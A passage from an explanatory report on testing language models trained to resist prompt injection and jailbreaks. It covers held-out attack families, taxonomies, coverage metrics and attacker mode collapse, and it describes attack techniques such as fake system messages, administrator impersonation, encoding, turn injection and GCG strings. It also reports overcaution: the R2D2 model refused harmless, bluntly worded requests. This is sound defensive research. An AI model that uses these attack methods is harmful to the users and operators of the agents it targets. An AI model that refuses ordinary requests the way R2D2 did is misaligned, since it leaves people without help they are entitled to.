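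The low rates on Haiku 5.5 are impressive because the same attackers did well against Qwen3.6-35B. AutoPI had more than 500 attempts at each scenario, and most of its few successes were in scenarios that the fixed attack had already broken. When it tried many techniques, it broke only two scenarios that the fixed attack had not, and no other attacker broke more than one. Damianakis and Psounis consider a frontier model trained against injection a stronger defence than those in the research literature, though they note that Nasr and colleagues used different attackers and budgets in their tests.

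However, nobody in this comparison trained an attacker against Haiku 5.5. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker had learned from OpenAI models, and PIMiner had built its library by attacking Qwen3.6-35B. AutoPI and AutoDojo responded to Haiku 5.5's behaviour, but the weights of the models writing their attacks didn't change. The experiment therefore shows that Haiku 5.5 resists several competent attackers, but not whether it would resist one that had learned to exploit it.

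Success against Qwen3.6-35B rules out some explanations for the low rates, such as a broken attack program, but the attacker may still be too weak for Haiku 5.5 in particular. Before its final stage of training, the *Climbing the Hill* attacker succeeded within ten attempts in only 6.1% of Terra's training cases, close to its 5.2% on Haiku 5.5. Further training raised its success rate against Terra to 45%. The same might happen with Haiku 5.5, although the few successes so far may not give the attacker enough variety to learn from.

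The obvious next experiment is to continue training that attacker against Haiku 5.5. This needn't be prohibitively expensive. When Damianakis and Psounis ran one such stage against Qwen3.6-35B, it took 28,800 calls to the model and 26 GPU-hours, though a commercial model would add access fees.

The attacker's progress during training would be as informative as its final success rate. If the attacker never succeeded, the run would provide little evidence about Haiku 5.5's robustness. The case for robustness would be much stronger if the attacker succeeded often enough to learn but still levelled off at a low success rate after plenty of further training, especially if attackers with different starting points did the same.

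Two controls would make an attacker's failure easier to interpret. The first is to confirm that the agent can do the attacker's task when a user asks for it. Damianakis and Psounis tested this 50 times per scenario with Qwen3.6-35B to estimate the highest success rate an attacker could reach. The second would be to train a copy of the defender with a known weakness and see whether the attacker finds it, since an attacker that missed it could easily have missed a real one.

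## What has to be held out of training, and how are attack families told apart?

A fresh attacker is new to the defender, but it may use techniques that the defender was trained against. Developers can make a test more independent by holding out certain attacks, tasks or attackers, which means using them only to measure the defender and not to train it. How to interpret the result depends on how much the held-out material differs from the training material.

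### From new wording to new attackers

Suppose a developer trained an email agent against an attacker that impersonates administrators. The table lists six kinds of held-out test, starting with the one closest to that training.

| Held out | Example | What a low failure rate suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New samples from the training attacker | Freshly written impersonations | The agent didn't just memorise the training emails | Every other technique |
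| New tasks | The impersonator wants a tax return, not a resignation letter | Resistance doesn't depend on what the attacker asks for | Other techniques and settings |
| New domains | The impersonation is on a web page | Resistance isn't limited to email | Other techniques |
| New techniques | The instructions are part of a story | The agent learned more than to distrust administrators | Techniques missing from the test |
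| A different attacker | Another team's attack program | Resistance isn't limited to the training attacker's habits | Whether the new attacker is strong, and whether its techniques are new |
| Human attackers | Contestants competing for a prize | People who can improvise also struggle | What more skilled or patient people would find |

A test on new attack techniques can contradict a test on familiar ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on fixed attacks and on attacks written by RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns by reinforcement. The model became more resistant to the kinds of attack it had trained on. Across several kinds of fixed attack held out of training, the average success rate also fell, from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of them, taken from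 the InjecAgent benchmark, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also reports that RL-Hammer's attacks had concentrated on two templates. The average hides the rise on InjecAgent, though that rise is small and comes from a single small model.

The order in the table is only approximate, because a different attacker may use familiar techniques. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the successful attacks in their comparison on Qwen3.6-35B and found a claim of authority in more than 99% of those by the *Climbing the Hill* attacker. An agent trained to distrust people who claim to be administrators might resist many of these attacks, so this attacker could be an easier test than a new technique, even though a different team built it.

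Held-out tasks may also be easier or harder than the training tasks. PIMiner's developers built its library of strategies using 20 of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, a benchmark for agents. In Damianakis and Psounis' tests, PIMiner succeeded in 7 of those 20 scenarios and 9 of the other 21. It may have gained nothing from seeing the first group, or the second group may have been easier, which would hide a gain. AutoPI, which had trained on neither group, succeeded in 4 of the first and 10 of the second, which suggests that the second was easier. The *Climbing the Hill* attacker succeeded in 7 and 8, which suggests that it wasn't, and 41 scenarios are too few to tell. A developer testing a hardened agent can check whether the held-out tasks differ in difficulty by running the same attacks on the agent as it was before hardening.

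### What training and testing may still share

Even if a developer holds out every attack, training and testing may share a judge or a base model. One model can also fill several roles within a single test. In the IPI Arena tests, Qwen3.6-35B was the target, wrote AutoPI's attacks, simulated the agent's tools and judged some of the results, including whether the agent had hidden the attack from the user.

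The rules for what counts as a valid attack are easier to overlook. He and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer only when the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. OpenAI's resignation letter attack would have earned nothing, because the agent never wrote the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. This reward gives no credit for attacks that disrupt the user's task, so training doesn't steer the attacker toward them, and a test with the same rule wouldn't count them. He and colleagues' tests do count them, because their attack success rate depends only on whether the agent completes the attacker's task.

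Some attacks never reach the defender because the model meant to write them refuses. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's attack-writing model produced no usable text in 24% of the attempts in its main search because it refused to pursue some of the attackers' goals. If a developer used that model to write both the training and test attacks, the same goals would be missing from both.

An attacker used in training often starts by imitating known attacks, so the developer also has to keep the held-out techniques out of the examples it imitates. He et al. did this when they trained the attacker for their defence, RETA.

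### Three ways to define a family

To hold out a technique, researchers need a way to decide which attacks use it. They often call a group of similar attacks a *family*, but they don't agree on what makes attacks similar. He et al. use the word both for the InjecAgent attacks, which come from a fixed template, and for six attack programs. A single program can use many techniques, and different programs can share a technique.

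The simplest way to tell attack families apart is to compare the attacks' text. Counting distinct strings works badly, since changing a few words creates a new string without changing the technique. A text *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, is less sensitive to exact wording. But two attacks may have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. For example, an impersonation about tax returns could be closer to a story about tax returns than to an impersonation about a resignation letter.

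Attackers rewarded for variety can also exploit these measures. According to Damianakis and Psounis, RL-Hammer's developers found that attackers could raise their scores by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text at the beginning. These changes increase the measured variety without exposing the defender to new techniques.

**A taxonomy.** Researchers can instead agree on a list of techniques in advance. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found that none of more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections used a standard set of categories. Earlier taxonomies had sorted attacks by how they reach the model, what the attacker wants, or how the attacker found them. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, considers only how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, each covering one part of the text that an attacker can change while still asking for the same thing:

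| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Telling the model to disregard earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source | Making the text look like a system message | 5 | 14 |
| How readable the text is | Encoding it or switching language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | Making the request part of a story | 4 | 13 |
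| The form of the reply | Dictating how the reply begins | 3 | 18 |

Two attacks with the same goal and the same route to the model share a construction if they match on all six parts. This makes the classes distinct in principle, but real attacks often belong to several. For example, an attacker who poses as an administrator is using a claim of authority, and is also faking the message's source if they format it as a system message. The typical hand-written attack in Damianakis and Psounis's collection combined three techniques from two classes.

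The taxonomy's boundaries are partly a matter of choice. PIAtlas doesn't count hiding an instruction from human readers, for example with invisible formatting, as a technique if the model reads the same text either way. For AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis added one sub-technique to the 131 in the published list, making 132, so that a technique without any sub-techniques would still get a test. They expect the list to grow as people discover new attacks.

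There is some evidence that the classes reflect real similarities. Damianakis and Psounis instructed an embedding model to focus on how each attack was constructed, then grouped the attacks by their embeddings without using the PIAtlas labels. The agreement between these groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Without the instruction, it was clearly lower.

A developer who holds out a PIAtlas technique has to label the finished attacks, because an attacking model doesn't always follow instructions. Damianakis and Psounis found the requested sub-technique in 73% of AutoPI's successful attacks from its first pass through the list, the broader technique in 78% and the class in 85%. Telling the training attacker to avoid stories, for example, might still leave some in the training data.

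**Learned components.** The third method finds recurring components in a collection of attacks and describes each attack as a combination of them. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, did this for jailbreaks, and He and colleagues adapted it to prompt injection as follows:

1. A language model reads each attack and writes a short explanation of its strategy.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $X$.
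3. An algorithm called *dictionary learning* looks for a smaller set of vectors, the columns of $V$, that can be combined to approximate every explanation. It solves

$$\min_{V,A}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-VA\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert A\rVert_{1,1}$$

where $A$ contains the weights of each combination. The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and the columns of $V$ can have a length of at most 1.

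4. For each component, a language model reads the five explanations most closely connected with it and writes a name and description.

One component He and colleagues found was pretending that the agent had finished its current task and then giving it new instructions. Another was disguising the attacker's goal as a to-do list item.

To measure how new an attack is, the method finds the components that best approximate the attack's explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely the descriptions of those components account for the attack.

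This method can represent an attack that mixes strategies and doesn't require anyone to list the techniques in advance. But it relies on a language model to describe each attack correctly, and the components depend on the collection and the value of $\alpha$. Two developers could therefore learn different components and disagree about whether the same attack was new.

None of these definitions guarantees that a defender will respond the same way to every attack in a family. KataGo still lost to unfamiliar rings after nine rounds of training against ring attacks. A family's usefulness for testing therefore depends partly on whether training against some of its members protects against the rest, which developers can measure.

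### The weakest class

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis express this with $R_c(f)$, the share of scenarios in which a defender $f$ survives a best-effort attacker that uses only techniques from class $c$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the full set of classes and the test covers only the classes in $S$, then

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c(f)\;\ge\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R_c(f)$$

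Leaving attack classes out of a test can raise the defender's worst result but never lower it. If the agent survives 98% of impersonations and 97% of encoded attacks but only 40% of stories, a test without stories gives a worst result of 97%. The agent benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis examined covered only two to four of the six classes. In the LLMail-Inject contest, people attacking a live defence used fake sources, obfuscation and social pressure much more often than these appear in the curated datasets.

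Even an attacker that can choose any technique may miss the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). With 150 attempts per scenario, a general adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. An attacker limited to *turn injection*, in which planted text imitates another turn in the conversation, succeeded in 64% of the same scenarios. If the general attacker was also free to use turn injection, a perfect search would have succeeded at least as often, so the attacker probably used too many attempts on weaker techniques.

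Even the result for the worst attack class can overstate the defender's robustness, because different classes may work in different scenarios. Some attacks may also work only when they combine classes, as colour changes and rotations did against image classifiers.

### Counting the techniques that work

The attack success rate doesn't show how many different weaknesses an attacker found. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also report *coverage*, the share of the taxonomy's classes, techniques or sub-techniques that appear in at least one successful attack. The table gives their results against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo.

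| Attacker | Attack success rate | Techniques, out of 34 | Sub-techniques, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo, without the hardest group of tasks | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |

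The attacker with the highest success rate found ten fewer working techniques than AutoPI did when AutoPI tried many. A developer who trained only on that attacker's successes could therefore miss weaknesses that AutoPI would reveal. Using several attackers helps somewhat, since PIMiner, AutoDojo and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker together covered 28 techniques.

AutoPI has an advantage here because it works through the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it. They labelled every attacker's successes without looking at which technique the attacker had intended, and compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead. PIMiner roughly matched AutoPI on one measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy and beat it on another, but AutoPI led on both in the scenarios that the fixed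 attack hadn't already broken.

Coverage can also credit techniques that didn't help an attack succeed. AgentDojo's fixed attack is a single template that contains five techniques, and all five count as working, though some may have contributed nothing. Removing one technique at a time and repeating the attack would help show which ones mattered.

Coverage can be low because the defender resisted the missing techniques or because the attacker never tried them. Developers therefore need to report which techniques the attacker tried as well as which ones worked.

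Defences can rank differently on coverage than on attack success rate. Damianakis and Psounis describe results from ASPIRE, another attack program, which measures coverage by counting combinations of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment. Of three defences, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate most, but MELON removed 18.8% of these combinations, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

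### Leaving out one family at a time

To find out how well training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, a developer can hold out each family in turn. With five families, the experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Label every training attack with all the families it uses.
2. Train five defenders, each without any attack that uses one of the families. Train a sixth on all five families. Use the same number of attacks and the same training method for all six.
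3. For each of the first five defenders, train a fresh attacker that can use only the missing family. Train similar attackers against the sixth defender and against the original model, one for each family.
4. Run all the attackers on the same new scenarios with the same attack budget.

The results might look like this, with invented attack success rates:

| Family | Original model | Trained on all five families | Trained on the other four |
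|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding instructions | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| Faking the source | 70% | 3% | 45% |
| Obfuscation | 40% | 2% | 30% |
| Social pressure | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| Stories | 30% | 1% | 9% |

Training on the other four families gives almost as much protection against overridden instructions as training on all five. Against fake sources, it gives only 37% as much, because the failure rate falls by 25 percentage points instead of 67. The defender trained on all five families fails 2% of the time on average. When a family is left out of training, the defender fails against it 19% of the time on average and 45% in the worst case. A sixth family that the developer hasn't thought of could turn out like any of these five.

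Mixed attacks make the experiment harder. If every attack combines two of the five families and all pairs are equally common, leaving out one family removes 40% of the training attacks, and the developer has to collect more of the others to keep the amount of training data equal. Testing only on mixed attacks would also be misleading. If stories are the missing family, a defender might reject an attack that combines a story with a claim of authority after recognising only the claim. The developer should also test on attacks that use the missing family alone.

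The experiment requires six rounds of adversarial training and fifteen fresh attackers, which would take a lot of compute for a large model. It also tests the training method more than the final product, since a developer would normally release the defender trained on all five families.

### Are unseen attacks really new?

Leaving out a family makes sense only if new families differ from the old ones. Dabas and colleagues doubt that most new jailbreaks do. They broke down the attacks from 32 papers, published over two years, into components they call skills. They found that combinations of a few earlier skills could largely account for attacks that weren't used to build the list of skills. The explanations improved as the list covered more skills.

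If attackers mostly recombine old skills, training on many combinations could protect a model against attacks that nobody has written yet. Dabas and colleagues tried this and report that the model resisted unseen attacks substantially better and refused few harmless requests. The improvement depended on covering more skills, not just on adding more training data.

A held-out attack with a new name may still use skills that appeared in training. Suppose the email agent has trained on stories and, separately, on encoded text. An encoded story is a new combination of the two. Resisting it is an achievement, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a skill it hasn't seen in training. A developer should report whether the held-out attacks contain new skills or only new combinations. Testing a new skill requires removing every training attack that uses it, including those from families with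 other names.

The finding has limits. A broad enough skill, such as making a request look legitimate, would account for almost any attack without helping a defender recognise it. Researchers also build on one another's papers, so published attacks may resemble each other more than they resemble attacks a determined criminal would invent. And small variations can matter even when the basic strategy is old, as they did for KataGo.

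### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test becomes less independent each time a developer uses its results to make a decision. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the email agent, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each one on a separate random sample of 100 held-out attacks. There is about a 70% chance that at least one version will record a failure rate of 5% or less by luck. If that happens and the developer releases the version with the lowest rate, the published rate will be half the true one or less.

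Testing on new attacks from the same family would correct for the luck, but not for changes the developer made in response to earlier results. If the agent keeps failing on stories, the developer might adjust the reward until it does better. No story would enter the training data, but the agent's resistance to stories would no longer be a good guide to its resistance to other unfamiliar attacks.

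He et al. used a held-out family in this way while developing RETA, to decide whether to reward their training attacker for strategies that the learned components didn't already explain. They divided the attacker's training into phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each defender on a family called ChatInject. With the reward, ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. He et al. took this as support for the reward, although the two runs started 30 percentage points apart and ended only five apart. This is a reasonable use of a held-out family, but because ChatInject informed the design, it would be a less independent test of the finished defence than a family that hadn't.

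A developer can divide the attack families into three groups, one for training, one for comparing versions and one for the final test. The final group should stay unused until the developer has stopped changing the defender. If the defender fails the final test and the developer fixes the problem, the next version needs a new final group. Families are much harder to replace than individual attacks, so an outside tester who keeps several families in reserve could be more useful than one with thousands of examples from a single family.

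## Do language models trained against one attacker resist others?

Training a language model against one attacker usually gives it some protection against others, but the amount varies widely. One model failed in 5.5% of cases against the attack it was trained against and in 60.8% against a different kind of attack. Other models have done much better against unfamiliar attackers, although some of those tests were easier than others.

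### Training against a single attack

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model called R2D2 against a jailbreak method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG attaches a string of characters to a harmful request, then repeatedly changes parts of the string, using the model's gradient to find changes that make a compliant reply more likely. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

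GCG needed about 20 minutes to build one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which was too slow to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 steps, they picked eight, improved them with five more rounds of GCG against the current model, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps, they restarted a fifth of the pool to add variety. The training loss was

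$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $x$ is a request with GCG's string attached, and $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the compliant reply $t$ that GCG is aiming for. The first term pushes this probability down. The second makes a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$, more likely, and the third trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

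Unlike the developers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, Mazeika and colleagues kept optimising the attacks as the model changed, much as in PGD training. But every attack in the pool came from GCG. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr, a model built from the same base without adversarial training, and with Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developers had hardened it over several rounds of attacks by people. It gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 harmful text requests.

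| Attack | How it works | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds an optimised string to the request | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Places the request in a template that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves new versions of hand-written jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | A language model revises the prompt after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
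| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several revisions at once | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2's training also helped against some other attacks. AutoDAN and the human jailbreaks succeeded much less often against it than against Zephyr. Against PAIR and TAP, however, R2D2 was only slightly more robust than a model with no adversarial training. Which model looks safer also depends on the test attack, since R2D2 looks about six times as robust as Llama 2 under GCG but less than one-sixth as robust under TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks to get robustness that generalises.

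R2D2's results also show something like the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in image classifiers. A hundred of HarmBench's requests come with supporting text, such as a profile of a person to be deceived. R2D2 complied with 48% of these without an attack, but with only 21% when GCG added its string. For Zephyr, adding the string raised compliance from 86% to 90%. R2D2 had probably learned to treat GCG's strings as a warning sign. An attacker who knew this would leave the string out, so GCG's success rate underestimated how often R2D2 would comply with these requests.

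The wording of the request mattered too. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests in the same blunt, imperative style as HarmBench's harmful ones. Zephyr answered all of them, and R2D2 answered 42.5%. R2D2 refused a plain instruction to tell a story but complied when asked politely, and polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. This may explain part of the pattern in the table, because GCG and the human jailbreaks keep the original request, including the style R2D2 tends to refuse, while PAIR and TAP can reword it completely.

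Mazeika and colleagues checked R2D2's usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where it scored 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model. MT-Bench didn't reveal R2D2's excessive refusals because its questions aren't worded like the training attacks. Several common knowledge tests also omit the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and R2D2 refuses much less without it.

### Does a more successful training attacker help?

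If one attack is too narrow, a developer might look for a training attacker that succeeds more often. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) tested this for email agents and similar systems and found that training against the more successful attacker often produced the weaker defender.

Two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were trained against undefended agents on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, and every injection that worked during the 250 training steps was saved. Against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Their success rates were closer against an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

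He and colleagues then trained new defenders on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the agent copies the actions it would have taken without the injection.

The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that neither training attacker had used. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise an injection up to about 250 times per task. The table gives the highest success rate among the three. Its last column shows defenders trained on attacks from PIPETTE-Red, He and colleagues' own attacker.

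| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

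Training against PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons, but only the first comparison shows a large difference. Two of the others differ by a single task and the third by two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that breaking twice as many training tasks doesn't guarantee a more robust defender, but it isn't enough to show that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

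He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks from those on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B agent, because each search could take about 250 attempts per task and they wanted to focus on tasks known to be vulnerable. The rates therefore probably overstate how often these attacks would succeed across all of AgentDojo. On the other hand, AgentDyn is an extension of AgentDojo, so although the tasks were new, the defenders had trained with some of the same tools and with similar attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account.

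Some of the lower attack success rates also came from agents that had become less capable. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40.2%. An agent that fails most ordinary tasks will probably also fail to carry out many of an attacker's instructions.

### Measuring mode collapse

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had broken many tasks by repeating the same few techniques. To test this, they used the learned-components method they had adapted from work on jailbreaks. After every 25 steps of each attacker's training, they learned a set of components from all its successful attacks so far, and a language model rated how well those components explained ChatInject's attacks. If the attacker kept finding new techniques, the set should have explained these unfamiliar attacks better as it grew.

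On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for the Qwen agent and 0.35 for the Llama agent. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first two of nine periods. Both attackers kept succeeding, but by this measure their later successes added almost nothing.

Both methods already reward variety, but these rewards depend on an attack's wording, not its technique. PISmith also largely removes its variety reward once attacks start working.

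The measurement covers only one unfamiliar family, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgments. PISmith's falling score is odd, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove the techniques already in it. He et al. suggest that repeated techniques crowd out rarer ones when the method learns its limited set of components. If so, the score partly measures how common each technique is, not just whether it appears. Frequency may still matter for training, since a defender that sees a technique twice in 7,000 examples may not learn much from it.

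Liu and colleagues found a similar collapse in jailbreaks by a more direct method. They trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another by co-training, then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks on the fixed defender, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in co-training. This supports the argument that co-training pushes an attacker to change its approach. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their co-trained attackers still collapsed, and two published remedies that encourage variety from word to word didn't solve the problem.

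### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues' attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward for working attacks that its past techniques don't explain:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\mathrm{ES}$ measures how well the existing components explain the attack. A successful attack that scores 0.25 earns an extra 0.75, while one that only rewords an old technique earns almost nothing extra. Because the reward is multiplied by $\Phi$, a failed attack earns no extra reward, however novel it is. PIPETTE-Red updates its components every 25 steps and keeps the records of earlier techniques, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an old technique.

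PIPETTE-Red's score on ChatInject rose to about 0.60 for the Qwen agent and 0.77 for the Llama agent. Its attacks produced the most robust defender in all four comparisons in the table. It broke 70.54% and 41.07% of training tasks, more than either rival, so an attacker can be both successful and varied.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward for new techniques, though. PIPETTE-Red trained on 12 tasks at each step and produced more working injections, while RL-Hammer and PISmith, with their standard settings, trained on four. The additional tasks could have helped PIPETTE-Red find more techniques even without the reward. A fairer test would run PIPETTE-Red with the same sampling and the reward switched off.

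The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the defender learns. Because the developer knows where the injection is during training, the method can compare, after each action, how likely the agent would have been to choose the same words if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. It rewards words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore. Another reward encourages the agent to check, before acting, whether each planned step serves the user's request.

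He and colleagues tested defenders trained this way on the same 40 tasks. The table compares them with the original models and with published defences for those models.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
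| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

For Qwen3.6-27B, the two defences had nearly the same average failure rate against five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, with 420 cases per attack: 0.52% for SecOPD and 0.48% for PIPETTE. The genetic search, which used a harder set of tasks, showed a clear difference between them.

The Qwen3.6-27B agent still completed most of its tasks after training, so PIPETTE's gains don't come from refusing to work. With no attack present, it completed 92.8% of its tasks, compared with 93.8% before training. Under the genetic search, it completed 90% of its user's tasks, down from 97.5%.

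These test attackers were independent of PIPETTE-Red in origin and method, and they responded to the finished defender. But they were fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks using standard instructions that didn't mention how PIPETTE works, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might achieve more.

### How well does co-training generalise?

Liu and colleagues compared their co-trained defenders with defenders trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives attack success rates for versions of Qwen2.5-14B on four sets of adversarial prompts. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary conversations.

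| Test prompts | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, a collection of human jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Co-training did better on three of the four sets and made no real difference on DAN. During training, though, the defender trained on fixed attacks quickly reached nearly perfect harmlessness against them, while the co-trained defender started badly and improved slowly. A developer who chose between them by training results would therefore have picked the one that generalised less well.

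WildJailbreak is the least independent of these tests, because Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrites requests taken from the same dataset. It also shows the largest advantage for co-training in percentage points. All four sets have fixed prompts, so none shows what would happen if an attacker could respond to the defender.

To test whether co-training helps against other attackers, Liu and colleagues used three attack programs built by other researchers. PAIR and AutoDAN work on single prompts, while X-Teaming plans an attack over a whole conversation. Judges other than the one used in training scored the results. The table shows attack success rates before and after co-training.

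| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every rate fell, even though the defenders had never trained against these programs, which is evidence of generalisation. But X-Teaming still broke the defenders in most cases, perhaps because Liu and colleagues' training game consists of single prompts. The comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't show whether co-training protects better against these attackers than training on fixed attacks would.

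Liu and colleagues tested whether their defenders had merely learned to score well with the judge used in training. They repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, a judge from a different family, instead of WildGuard. The new defender did better than the original on eight of 11 measures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5-7B defender together with a separate attacker of either 7 or 14 billion parameters. They compared the results with Liu and colleagues' method and with AdvGame, which also uses separate models but trains each on pairs of better and worse outputs. The last column of the table shows the share of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each defender answered. The other columns show attack success rates.

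| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

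AdvGame had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate on all four sets, but it refused many more harmless requests than the GRPO defenders. In relative terms, the GRPO defenders improved least on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attacker had collapsed to a few approaches that don't resemble DAN's jailbreaks. That would fit He and colleagues' results, but nobody has tested it by co-training the same defender with a more varied attacker.

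These prompts are also fixed. The ranking is provisional because Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from AdvGame's developers, and when Liu and colleagues tested their 7B defender themselves, they got 22.2% on DAN, not 36.6%.

Results can also vary considerably between runs of the same method. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their defender three times with different random seeds, its failure rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They normally train the attacker alone before co-training. Without this step, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. An untrained attacker loses so often at first that the defender gets little useful practice. Starting with a strong attacker therefore seems to help, but the results vary too much to measure the benefit precisely from three runs.

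### Google's experience with Gemini

Published experiments mostly use small models, so developers' experience with larger ones is a useful check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google used what it learned to improve Gemini 2.5, including through adversarial training.

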